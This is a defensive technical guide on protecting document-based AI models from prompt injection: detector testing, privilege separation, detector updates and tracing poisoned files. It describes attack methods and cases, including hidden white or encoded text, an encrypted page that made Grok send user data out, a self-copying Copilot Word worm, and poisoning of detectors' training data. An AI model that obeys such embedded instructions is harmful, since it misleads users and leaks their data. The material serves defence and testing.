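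### Checking what the model produced

A **fixed output schema** lists the fields and relation types that the model may return, and a program rejects anything else. This keeps commentary out of a field meant for a part number. But rejections are weak evidence of an attack, because some models often break the format on harmless text. When Bakhtiari and colleagues had two models write multiple-choice questions from the Panasonic documents, their format filters removed 43% of Qwen3-30B's output and 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.6's. A schema does not catch false values in the right format, such as P7 → uses → S4, or instructions inside free-text fields such as summaries.

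**Linking each fact to its source** means storing the exact words that support it and their position on the page. A program can confirm that the words are there, and a reviewer can see whether they support the fact. This catches facts that the model invented. If a model also transcribed the page, the link has to lead to the page image, because checking against the transcript would only compare one model's output with another's. These checks can't detect a false statement in the source or a warning that the model left out. Deleting a bad document alone leaves its relations and summaries in the graph, but the links show which ones to remove.

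**Comparing two extractors** works best when they fail in different ways. Traditional OCR pairs well with a vision-language model because it doesn't correct odd words to more plausible ones. Two models with the same image encoder are a poor pair, since Han and colleagues found that the watermarks they tested could fool both. Even a good pair will disagree on many harmless tables, so the operator may want to compare only prices, dates, part numbers and words such as "not". The comparison also won't catch a false sentence that both extractors read correctly.

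**Removing the extracting model's tools and privileges** limits what an embedded instruction can do during extraction. The model should not be able to access the network, run code or read other documents, and it should process one file at a time so that one supplier's text can't affect another's. A separate program should check the model's output and write it to the store. The model can still copy the instruction into its output, where an assistant that does have tools may later retrieve it.

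## Testing detectors on attacks they have not seen

Developers usually test a detector on attacks much like the ones they trained it on. Attackers may use other kinds, and the detector's recall on those can be far lower than the published figure. A held-out test estimates this drop by keeping a whole attack type out of the training data and using it only for testing.

### Why benchmark scores run high

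Researchers often build training data from templates. They write a few dozen attack sentences, insert each one into many documents, shuffle the results and set aside a tenth for testing. Most test items then closely resemble training items, for example by containing the same attack sentence in a different document. A detector can get a perfect score by learning the templates, so the score is weak evidence that it will catch attacks worded differently.

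Combining public datasets doesn't solve this. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Several contain only attacks and several only harmless text, so a classifier could do well by recognising the dataset, for example by learning that anything laid out like an Enron email is harmless. A classifier trained only to identify the dataset was right up to 96.6% of the time.

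Fomin measured the effect with AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt. The detectors were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when every dataset appeared in both training and testing. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on it. Across four models, the AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points.

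The AUC was still high at 0.912, but recall on the datasets containing only attacks ranged from 43% to 99%. Recall also depended on the model. The classifier caught 98.9% of one set of attacks on AI agents when it used Llama and none when it used a small Qwen model.

### Running a held-out test

1. Sort the attacks into types by how they work, not by which dataset they came from. Keep all versions of one template in the same type.
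2. Remove one type from the training data, and from any data used to choose settings.
3. Train the detector and set its threshold on harmless documents, using the false positive rate the reviewers can handle.
4. Measure recall on the withheld type, and the false positive rate on harmless controls.
5. Put that type back, withhold the next one, and repeat until every type has had a turn.
6. Report the recall for each type, the average, and the worst result.

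A detector's worst result on any attack type matters because an attacker can choose the type. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested a set of detectors on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained embedded instructions of five types. Together, the detectors caught 22 of the 30 (73%). They caught all 18 attempts to steal data, change the model's role or misuse its tools, but only one of the six attempts to extract the system prompt. The hybrid detector in *CrackedPDFs* also did well on average but failed on acrostics.

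The choice of attack types affects how hard the test is. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn and found recall between 99.9% and 100%, with no false positives. All four families aimed to make a model reveal its system prompt, so the result doesn't show that the detector would catch attacks with other aims.

Operators who use someone else's detector can't remove anything from its training data, and often don't know what is in it. They can still test each attack type separately at a fixed threshold. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested one ProtectAI classifier and two versions of Prompt Guard this way, setting each to flag about 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. They scored the missed attacks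 as almost certainly harmless, so sending borderline scores to a reviewer would not have caught them.

### Harmless controls

Recall on a withheld type means little without a matching set of harmless documents, because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. The controls should resemble the attacks closely enough to expose shortcuts:

- the same file without the injected text
- harmless text in the same carrier, such as an ordinary image description
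- visible instructions to people, as in a manual
- articles that quote or discuss prompt injection

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, show how much such controls can reveal. They studied detectors that read the internal activations of AI agents. On the usual test, a baseline that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 without reading a word. The researchers then trained the same classifier on the usual data and on data that also included matched harmless examples. These are the median false positive rates over six models, in applications that both classifiers had seen in training:

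| Harmless control | Usual training data | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation without the injection | 59% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 95% | 11% |
| Ordinary instruction to a person | 81% | 33% |

Neither classifier had trained on the ordinary instructions, a third of which still caused false alarms. The matched examples also lowered recall on attacks without special formatting, from 89% to 58% at the same threshold, in applications absent from the training data. Operators therefore need to measure recall and false positives again after any change to the training data.

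### The position-neutral dataset

In many datasets the injected instruction always appears in the same place, so a detector can learn to recognise the position rather than the instruction. Akhi's *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (November 2026) describes a dataset that avoids this, with 5,441 synthetic prompts in 16 categories. Most consist of a task, such as summarising, and a quoted document, with one extra instruction either inside the quotation or after it.

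Harmful and harmless instructions appear in both positions. A harmful one might ask the model to reveal its system prompt, while a harmless one might ask a colleague to correct a due date or ask the model to keep its reply brief. A rule based only on position was right 54.4% of the time, barely better than chance. The harmless prompts also use words common in attacks, such as "ignore" and "override".

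Akhi trained a classifier based on DeBERTa-v3, a small language model. It scored 100% on a random tenth of the training prompts, but about 70% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. A second test used new documents and new wording, and included three attack types that Akhi had kept out of training: encoded or scrambled text, instructions split into parts, and other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with the 66% that calling every prompt malicious would have scored. The classifier caught 65.7% of the attacks and flagged 5.7% of the harmless prompts.

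A repeat of the experiment gave the recall for each type, shown here beside ProtectAI's second classifier:

| Attack type | Prompts | In Akhi's training data | Akhi's classifier | ProtectAI v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded or scrambled text | 300 | No | 18.2% | 100% |
| Split instruction | 180 | No | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Other languages | 8 | No | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Instruction inside the document | 190 | Yes | 100% | 78.9% |
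| Instruction after the document | 133 | Yes | 100% | 80.5% |

The average over the three withheld types is 60% and the worst is 18%. Akhi withheld all three at once, which is harder than withholding each in turn because the classifier can't learn about one from the other two. Eight prompts are too few to say much about other languages.

ProtectAI's classifier did better on the withheld attack types, probably because its training data covered similar attacks. But it also flagged 44 of the 50 harmless encoded prompts Akhi gave it, so its perfect recall on encoded attacks may mostly reflect a tendency to flag any encoded text.

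Akhi's classifier picked up the same habit. Training on more prompts of the existing types didn't consistently help, and neither did a larger model. Adding just 24 examples of encoded and split attacks raised accuracy on the remaining prompts from 66.7% to 96.5%, which looks like a cheap and nearly complete fix. Akhi then tried 200 prompts with structures that appeared nowhere in the dataset:

| Prompts flagged | Before the 24 examples | After |
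|---|---|---|
| Encoded, malicious | 23% | 96% |
| Encoded, harmless | 8% | 91% |
| Split, malicious | 96% | 100% |
| Split, harmless | 23% | 65% |

All 24 examples were malicious, so the classifier learned to treat encoded text as an attack. It would raise many false alarms in a store of software documentation, which contains plenty of harmless encoded strings. Anyone who retrains a detector after a failed test needs to include harmless examples in the same form as the attacks.

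The dataset is synthetic, and real attacks may be harder to detect. Akhi's classifier caught 22% of 60 injections written by people, taken from a public dataset by the company deepset, and the two versions of ProtectAI's classifier caught 42% and 37%. Deepset's own classifier, trained on other prompts from the same dataset, caught 98%, but it also flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts in Akhi's held-out test.

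### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a detector catches all 100 attacks of one type. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in 100 independent trials is (1 − *p*)^100. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* for which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A detector that catches all 100 test attacks could therefore still miss about 3 in every 100. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the general formula, 1 − α^(1/*n*), for medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. Here *n* is the number of patients, or in this case attacks, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. When *n* is above about 30, 3/*n* is a good approximation.

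| Attacks tested, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Small tests can miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that fails on one in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of completing a 313-prompt benchmark without a failure.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which template-based attacks usually are not. If the 100 attacks are 20 versions of each of five templates, and the detector either catches or misses a template every time, the test has effectively five trials and the upper limit is 45%. Real data usually falls between this case and full independence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that the standard error of a benchmark score can be more than three times larger once the calculation accounts for related questions.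 An operator can learn more from 100 different templates than from 1,000 variations on ten.

The limit also applies only to the type of attack in the test. Testing a detector on a hundred white-on-white instructions doesn't measure how well it catches acrostics, even if it catches all hundred. The limit doesn't cover adaptive attacks like those in Guo and Wei's web test.

### The case for limiting the model instead

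In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Some researchers conclude that detectors are the wrong main defence. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors need extremely low false positive rates, require constant retraining, and leave the model exposed to every attack they miss. These researchers prefer to assume that an embedded instruction will reach a model and to limit what the instruction can do.

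Privilege separation splits the work between a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted document but can't take any action, and a privileged model, which can act but never reads the document. In the strictest version, nothing passes from the first to the second, so the system can't do tasks where the action depends on what the document says.

Type-directed privilege separation passes on information only as whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values, or choices from a list fixed in advance, none of which can carry a command written by an attacker. The system also limits the length of lists so that nobody can spell out a message in numbers. If a purchasing assistant worked this way, the quarantined model could read a supplier's price list and return a price of 40, the currency "EUR" and "yes" for in stock, but it could not pass on a hidden line asking the assistant to recommend that supplier.

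Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each with and without this protection. In the protected versions, the shopping agent received two scores for each product review instead of its text. The calendar agent received proposed time slots instead of emails. The bug-fixing agent received the type of bug and the relevant files and line numbers instead of the bug report.

| Agent | Tasks completed without protection | Tasks completed with protection | Attack success without protection | Attack success with protection |
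|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros are more convincing than a perfect score from a detector would be, because they follow from the design and the tests only confirmed them. But the bug-fixing agent succeeded a third less often, because a bug report's wording often explains the problem better than a list of line numbers. The designers also had to test extensively to find the right fields for that agent, and each system has to run at least two models.

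Users of an assistant that answers questions from documents want prose, so a model has to read the passages to write the answer, and an instruction embedded in them can still distort what it writes. The protection is most useful where document text can trigger an action, as with the email assistant that sent out SSH keys in Chang and colleagues' test, and there it deserves priority over a better detector. It helps much less when an assistant can only answer questions.

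### What independent signals add

Detectors can still make attacks harder, especially when they look for different things, because the same file then has to get past all of them. An attacker who rewords a hidden instruction may get past a text classifier, but a detector that compares the extracted text with the rendered page can still find words that are missing from the page. Making the words visible would remove that mismatch, but anyone reading the page could then see them.

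Munirathinam found some support for this. One detector, which looks for abrupt changes in writing style, had a perfect F1 on a benchmark designed with knowledge of how it worked. On the 50 new business documents, it caught none of the 30 attacks, while the combined set caught 22. In a separate test with 20 attacks written to evade the style detector, it again caught none, and the full set caught all 20. With the main text classifier switched off, the others still caught 14. However, these attacks targeted only one detector, and an attacker who knew about the whole set would try to evade all of it. The combined set's F1 on the business documents also implies that it flagged two of the 20 clean ones.

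A second detector helps to the extent that it catches attacks the first one misses. If each detector misses 20% of attacks, both will miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but may miss close to 20% if they have the same weakness. All three detectors that Biswas tested, from two companies, passed with high confidence instructions that changed the form of the model's answer, for instance by translating or encoding it. An operator can check for shared weaknesses by counting the attacks that both detectors miss in the held-out test.

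Using different kinds of signal is more promising than using several similar classifiers. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) found no detector that was best in every setting. Adding signals such as fake system messages and attempts to redefine the model's role modestly improved text classifiers in some settings. For documents, an operator can also check the file's structure, its source, and whether the extracted text matches the rendered page, none of which depends on the wording.

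### False values in valid fields

Privilege limits, like a fixed output schema, do not stop false content. The price list's false recall claim would reach the purchasing assistant as a "yes" in a field for recalls. Jacob and colleagues say their method does not prevent this kind of deception. The method in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) also restricts answers to fixed types. It had an attack success rate of 0% on a benchmark of injected instructions, but an attacker can still corrupt the values that the agent receives.

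Combining several sources helps with some of these errors. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent uses the median score of all a product's reviews, so one dishonest review among many has little effect. But a price list is often the only source for its prices, in which case the purchasing assistant would act on whatever number the extractor produced.

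## Updating detectors and re-screening stored documents

A held-out test measures how well a detector catches unfamiliar attacks at the time of the test. Recall can fall later even if the detector stays the same, because attackers change their wording and hiding places and the software around the detector changes. An updated detector screens only documents that arrive after the update. Poisoned documents that the old version missed stay in the store, and the assistant keeps using them in its answers.

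### How quickly detectors age

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how a jailbreak detector's performance changed over time, using chatbot prompts from February to December 2023. The data included 3,900 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules, and 19,650 harmless prompts. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The study assumes attackers don't know about the detector, so an attacker who tests files against it could probably make it fail sooner.

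Evidence from other areas of security is mixed. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors for the domain names that malware generates to contact its controllers. Even models trained on 2023 data got much worse within a year or two, so yearly retraining brought only short-lived gains. But a detector in *PP3D* (2025), which uses images of web pages to identify those that manipulate visitors, caught 97.8% of attacks from campaigns collected well after its training, at a 1% false positive rate. The operator of a RAG system can measure how fast a detector is ageing by testing it each month on attacks collected since its release.

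Extractors change too, as pandoc did when a newer version began returning off-page text boxes from Word files. A detector threshold set on the old output may not suit the new output. A hosted service can change without a new version being announced, so the canary audit has to run on a schedule as well as after known upgrades.

### Attacks from 2026

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. The email gave its human reader a password-protected attachment that led to malware or stolen credentials. Hidden text was meant to make the reader's AI assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. The email came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it pass filters that judge the sender's reputation. A store that indexes mailboxes and sets trust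 levels from such scores would have marked it as trusted too.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. It found that instructions of this kind are commonly hidden in HTML comments, text made invisible with CSS, zero-width characters and Base64, which encodes data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. The cleaning procedure for web pages removes the first three but not Base64, because all its characters are visible and legitimate.

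Hidden text can also be harmless in itself. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reported in July that Barracuda had identified more than a million phishing attacks containing large amounts of hidden, innocent text. People don't see this padding, but email scanners read it, and it can make the whole message look more ordinary to them. Stripping invisible text before the detector runs removes the padding, whatever it contains.

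SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (August 2026) described an attack on the AI assistant Grok. A web page contained encrypted instructions, which Grok decrypted while summarising the page and then followed, sending the user's data to an outside address. A detector that scans the page as text finds only meaningless characters.

Retraining a text classifier on such pages would probably teach it to flag all encrypted or encoded text, as happened with Akhi's classifier. An operator can instead keep long unreadable blocks out of the index unless they belong in the source, as they do in software documentation. Blocking the assistant's requests to unknown addresses limits the damage if an instruction gets through.

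En Klype Salt, the blog of the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy, describes an instruction hidden in a Word file that affects Microsoft's Copilot assistant. When someone uses the file as source material, Copilot may alter the new document and copy the instruction into it. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved the figures in a financial report. Copilot kept copying the instruction into new documents after the original file was gone, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. The user didn't have to attach the file, because Copilot could find it while searching the user's OneDrive.

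| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft |
| 3 April | Microsoft releases a first fix, as part of a new editing feature |
| 9 April | The original wording no longer works, but an instruction to change financial figures does |
| 14 July | Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to GPT-5.5 as a second fix |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduces the attack with the newer GPT-5.6 |
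| 28 July | Måløy publishes the findings after 144 days, with the attack still working |

Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure*, explains that the worm's instruction was in white, eight-point type, and that Word drops colour and font size before passing the text to the model. The operator of a document store could remove text formatted this way during extraction, regardless of its wording.

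### The update cycle

1. **Collect samples.** Useful sources include files that reviewers have confirmed as malicious, complaints about wrong answers, published attacks and the operator's own tests. Alerts alone are a biased sample because they contain only what the detector already catches, so reviewers should also check some documents that it passed.

2. **Reproduce the failure.** Run the original file through the extractor version and settings that first processed it, and save the text after every step. Then repeat the run without the attack text. If the original no longer causes a wrong answer, compare the current software with the recorded versions to find out what has changed.

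3. **Decide where the fix belongs.** The saved text usually settles this:

| What the saved text shows | Where to fix it |
|---|---|
| Words or values that differ from the visible page | Extractor |
| Comments, invisible characters or encoded blocks that readers don't need | Cleaning step |
| A visible instruction, correctly extracted, that the detector scored as harmless | Detector |
| An instruction that the detector flagged but the pipeline indexed anyway | Quarantine or indexing job |
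| A false statement without an instruction | Rules on sources |

4. **Retrain, if the fault is in the detector.** Train on variants of the new attack together with earlier attacks and harmless text in the same form. A fix to the extractor or the cleaning step works for any wording, while a retrained detector may work only for wordings similar to its examples.

5. **Test the new version.** Use every attack from past incidents, new variants kept out of training as in a held-out test, and a large sample of the company's harmless files. Set the threshold again, because the same score may mean something different in the new version.

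6. **Release in stages.** At first the new version scores arriving documents while the old one still decides what to block. Suppose the old version flags 12 documents in a week and the new one flags 60, with ten in common. Reviewers then check the 50 new alerts and the two that disappeared. If the results are good, the new version takes over for one source and then for the rest.

7. **Keep a way back.** Save the old model, threshold, cleaning rules and extractor settings together, so that the operator can restore a combination that worked. The pipeline should also record which version made each decision, because restoring the old detector does not undo what the new one let in.

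8. **Re-screen the store** with the new version.

### The cycle in a working product

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely automated version of this cycle at Sangfor Technologies, which sells a detector for chat conversations. A person first confirms each new threat and supplies at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the system retrains and tests the detector. One round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours.

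The harmless half of the detector's training examples depends on the type of threat. If the threat is a new style, such as requests rewritten in classical Chinese, the harmless examples are harmless requests in the same style. If the threat is a new subject, such as help with gambling, they are legitimate questions about gambling. This makes it harder for the detector to rely on style or subject alone.

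The system releases a new version of the detector only if its F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five percentage points on any earlier threat. If F1 on the new threat is below 90%, the system generates new training data. If the version fails in any other way, the system trains it for an extra round. After two failed attempts, a person takes over.

Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data. After six updates, F1 on the first new threat was 96.2%, compared with 96.7% just after training. The final version did better than the original on five of six general benchmarks and 0.2 points worse on the other.

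An operator copying the release rule should change it to compare each new version with the best earlier one. The rule now compares each version only with the one before, so a detector could lose five points at every update and still pass. The operator should also check the false alarm rate, which F1 does not measure directly. On the gambling threat, the detector scored 98.6% but flagged 1.5% of harmless conversations. At that rate, a document store would produce about 150 alerts for every 10,000 harmless files.

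Sangfor's system also searches for threats that nobody has reported. It converts each conversation to a vector, measures the average distance to the ten nearest training examples, and keeps conversations whose distance exceeds the 99th percentile within the training data. A person then examines any cluster of at least 30 of these conversations. The same search could find new kinds of material in a document store, but it would probably miss a single poisoned file because a cluster needs at least 30 members. Anomaly detection on individual chunks also did little better than chance in Källman and Sjödahl's Swedish test.

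### When to update before the schedule

A monthly or quarterly schedule suits gradual change. Some events call for starting the cycle at once:

- Someone confirms that a malicious document reached the store or affected an answer.
- A newly published attack works on a test copy of the pipeline.
- A canary that the extractor used to drop appears in its output, or visible text goes missing.
- Recall on recent attacks falls below the operator's minimum.
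- The number of alerts changes sharply. If a typical month brings 50 alerts, chance alone usually moves the total by about √50, or seven, so a month with 90 needs an explanation.
- The company adds a new source, file format or language.
- The assistant gains the ability to send messages, run code or make purchases.

An operator can use a temporary rule to quarantine every file with the new feature immediately, while working through the retraining cycle. The rule needs an expiry date, because a rule written in a hurry for one incident can otherwise raise false alarms for years.

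### What AdaptiveGuard recovered

A detector can also learn from new attacks one example at a time, which is called continual learning. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, developed such a system with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer assistant uses RAG. They first tested an existing detector, LlamaGuard-8B, on 100 harmful prompts in their original wording and in three disguised forms:

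| Form of the prompt | Share caught by LlamaGuard-8B |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 72% |
| Inside a role-play template | 50% |
| Inside program code | 20% |
| Encoded as Base64 | 12% |

The requests were the same in all four rows, so the change of form alone caused the drop.

AdaptiveGuard is a much smaller classifier, with 137 million parameters, that also checks whether a prompt looks unfamiliar. It turns the prompt *x* into a list of numbers *f*(*x*) and calculates its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in the training data. For class *c*, with average μ_c, the distance is:

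d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

The matrix Σ describes how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together, so an unusual combination increases the distance more than an ordinary fluctuation does. A prompt is unfamiliar if both distances exceed a threshold, such as the 99th percentile of the training distances. With this threshold, the check detected 95.5% of 1,050 prompts disguised in ten ways.

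Each unfamiliar prompt then triggers a small update that changes only a set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 50 other prompts for each type of attack. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, though the slowest type took 38. The final rate was 100% for the typical attack type and 90% for the worst. Base64 and translation into Zulu were among the hardest to learn.

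The detector also kept most of its earlier ability. On 954 ordinary prompts, its F1 stayed around 85%, changing by no more than 0.4 points during the updates. When Yang and colleagues retrained all its weights instead, F1 on these prompts was 80%.

Both F1 scores are weak evidence, because 640 of the 954 prompts were unsafe. A detector that flagged every prompt would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 67% and an F1 of about 80%. The fully retrained version, which caught every disguised attack, may therefore have been flagging almost everything. The other version's F1 of 85% is better, but all the update prompts were malicious, so the false positive rate on harmless prompts in the same disguises would be more useful to know.

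Yang and colleagues also updated one copy of the detector on all ten attack types in sequence, and it caught every test prompt. But they tested each type just after training on it, so the result doesn't show whether the detector still recognised the first type after learning the tenth.

All these tests used user prompts, not documents, and the ordinary training prompts were under 100 characters. A malicious sentence in a chunk of normal text might not make the whole chunk look unfamiliar. The method also depends on attacks having an unusual form. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on false claims about territory and false advice that could cause physical harm, the novelty check never triggered, and the final F1 scores were 19% and 70%, respectively. A false recall notice in a supplier's price list would look as ordinary as those prompts.

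### How updates go wrong

Training a detector on new attacks can erase what it learned about earlier ones. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) traces the problem to research from 1989 and describes three remedies. Developers can penalise changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, mix stored examples from those tasks into the new training data, or give each new task its own parameters.

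Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, measured forgetting while training a model to resist nine kinds of embedded instruction, one after another. They used a score called backward transfer:

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ (m_T,j − m_j,j)

Here *T* is the number of attack types, m_j,j is the share of attacks of type *j* that the model resists just after training on that type, and m_T,j is the share it resists at the end. The sum covers every type except the last. If the model resisted 90% of attacks of one type at first and 67% at the end, that type would contribute −0.23 to the sum.

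The training method made a large difference. With one common method, backward transfer was −0.231, even though the researchers mixed in stored examples of earlier attacks. A method that scores the model's current answers gave +0.028, a slight improvement on earlier attack types. Replaying the examples the model handled worst left an overall attack success rate of 3.5%, compared with 16.3% for random replay. On two other base models, backward transfer was sometimes negative, reaching −0.052. These results are for a model that answers questions, not a separate detector, but an operator can calculate backward transfer for a detector by using recall instead of the share of attacks resisted.

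Ming and colleagues reduce the risk by retraining from the same base model for each update, using data from all earlier threats. A bad update therefore does not carry over to the next version. This is practical for a small detector if the operator keeps the old training examples.

Updating a detector can raise its false alarm rate. Updates often concentrate on difficult cases, because these are what reviewers see. Ming and colleagues tried training on only the examples that the current detector got wrong or was unsure about. On the gambling threat, the new version flagged 8.8% of harmless conversations and caught 89.9% of harmful ones. Adding some of the easy examples reduced false alarms to 1.5% and raised detection to 98.9%. Small increases can also add up over several updates. If a detector's false positive rate starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.2 points in each of five updates, it ends at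 1.5%, which triples the number of false alarms reviewers must check.

An updated detector may overfit to the incident that prompted the update, catching the original file but missing a slightly different one. The first Copilot fix stopped Måløy's original wording, but an instruction with a different task worked six days after the fix was released. *REPLICANT* (2026) shows the same problem in malware detection. Retraining on newly collected samples helped detectors keep up with ordinary changes in software, but software modified to evade them still succeeded 88% to 98% of the time. Including such modified samples in each round of retraining cut the stronger attack's success rate to 0.6%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Testers should therefore try to get variants of the attack past each update before its release.

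Attackers can poison a detector's updates by getting bad examples into its training queue. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoning 1% of a detector's training data could make it flag up to 100% of harmless prompts of a chosen kind or miss up to 96% of malicious ones. The false positives can be concentrated in one format, subject or company name, so the average rate across all harmless files may look normal. Before releasing an update, an operator should compare false positive rates separately for each supplier, file format and subject.

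Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation in their otherwise automated system partly to make poisoning harder. An operator can also limit how many training examples come from one sender and inspect a sample of the examples a model generates from an incident. The main test set should contain nothing from the feedback queue, so that an attacker who poisons the training data can't also alter the test.

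Automatic labels carry a similar risk. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week using its own earlier decisions as labels. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 95.8% for the version they never retrained, and did as well as one that received human labels. The method worked because the attacks changed slowly. When people had labelled only the first week of data instead of the first month, recall was 97.3% at a 0.3% false positive rate, against 99.8% with human labels throughout. An attacker might exploit automatic labelling, because if the detector passes a malicious file, the next version trains on it as harmless text.

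### Why each update means screening the store again

Suppose a supplier's file arrived in March, researchers described its hiding method in July, and the operator updated the detector in August. The new version will stop the next such file, but the system is already using the March file to answer questions. Every improvement to the extractor, the cleaning step or the detector can change whether a stored document would pass screening.

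The change determines how much of the pipeline has to run again:

| What changed | Start again from |
|---|---|
| Text detector or its threshold | Stored text |
| Cleaning rules | Saved output of the extractor |
| Extractor, visibility check or rendering method | Original file |

An operator who kept only chunks can't re-screen the original files. Downloading a file again is unreliable because its owner may have replaced it with a harmless version, or an attacker may have replaced it with a more harmful one. The pipeline should therefore keep every original outside the searchable store, with its source, arrival date and hash (a short code calculated from the file's exact contents). It should also record the detector's score and the versions and settings of the extractor, cleaning rules and detector.

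The time needed to re-screen stored documents depends on the check. A static PDF scanner that takes 0.3 seconds per file needs a little over eight hours for 100,000 files on one machine. Rendering and reading all of them at 20 seconds each would take about 23 days, so the operator might start with the files that the scanner flags and then move on to those from outside the company.

The number of alerts can be a bigger obstacle to re-screening than computing time. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, 100,000 harmless files produce 500 alerts, or ten months of work for reviewers who can handle 50 a month. Reviewers can skip files they cleared earlier if the updated detector gives no new reason for suspicion. They can start with documents that the assistant has used recently or that are available to an assistant that can take actions. Files that combine hidden text with an instruction should be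 removed from search results as soon as they are flagged.

### Tracing one bad file

Suppose a supplier emailed a price list as a PDF in March, and an employee saved it to a shared drive. In October, an improved visibility check finds a line of white text on page 3 with an instruction for the assistant to recommend this supplier. The pipeline had split the file into 12 chunks, and the hidden line was in the seventh.

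The operator first marks the file as unavailable, so that searches no longer return its chunks, and turns off the answer cache. This stops further harm while the investigation continues. The operator also blocks the file's hash at the start of the pipeline, because the next scheduled scan of the shared drive would otherwise import the file again.

The trace then follows the records from the file to everything made from it. A hash search finds an identical copy in an indexed mailbox, also split into 12 chunks. The log of retrieved passages shows that 41 answers used at least one chunk from either copy, and nine of them are still cached. An employee had used one answer in a purchasing report and saved the report to the shared drive, where the pipeline split it into five chunks.

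| Item | Number | How to find it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price list and emailed copy | 2 files | File hash | Move to quarantine |
| Their chunks and embeddings | 24 of each | File identifiers | Delete |
| Summaries of the two files | 2 | File identifiers | Delete |
| Overview of 30 suppliers' price lists | 1 | List of its sources | Rebuild from the other 29 |
| Cached answers | 9 | Retrieval log | Delete |
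| Purchasing report | 1 file | Log of drafted documents | Move to quarantine and check |
| Its chunks and embeddings | 5 of each | File identifier | Delete until the check is complete |

The overview may say only that the supplier is "recommended", so a search for the hidden sentence would not find it. Without a record of the overview's sources, the operator would have to discard and rebuild every summary made since March. The overview and the purchasing report may also have influenced later answers, so the operator has to trace them in the same way as the price list. Because Måløy's instruction copied itself into new documents, the operator has to search each generation of files until no more affected files turn up.

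Searching by hash finds only exact copies. If someone opened the price list and saved it again, the hash would change, so the operator should also search for the hidden sentence and for documents with nearly identical text. Saved user memories need checking as well. According to iTnews, Måløy disclosed an attack in June in which a web page caused Copilot to store an unwanted memory that affected later sessions until the user deleted it by hand.

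Deleting the cached answers doesn't correct what people have already read. According to the log, 15 of the 41 answers were generated with the chunk containing the hidden line, and six of those 15 recommended the supplier. The operator can contact the six people who asked, and someone in purchasing can check whether any orders followed.

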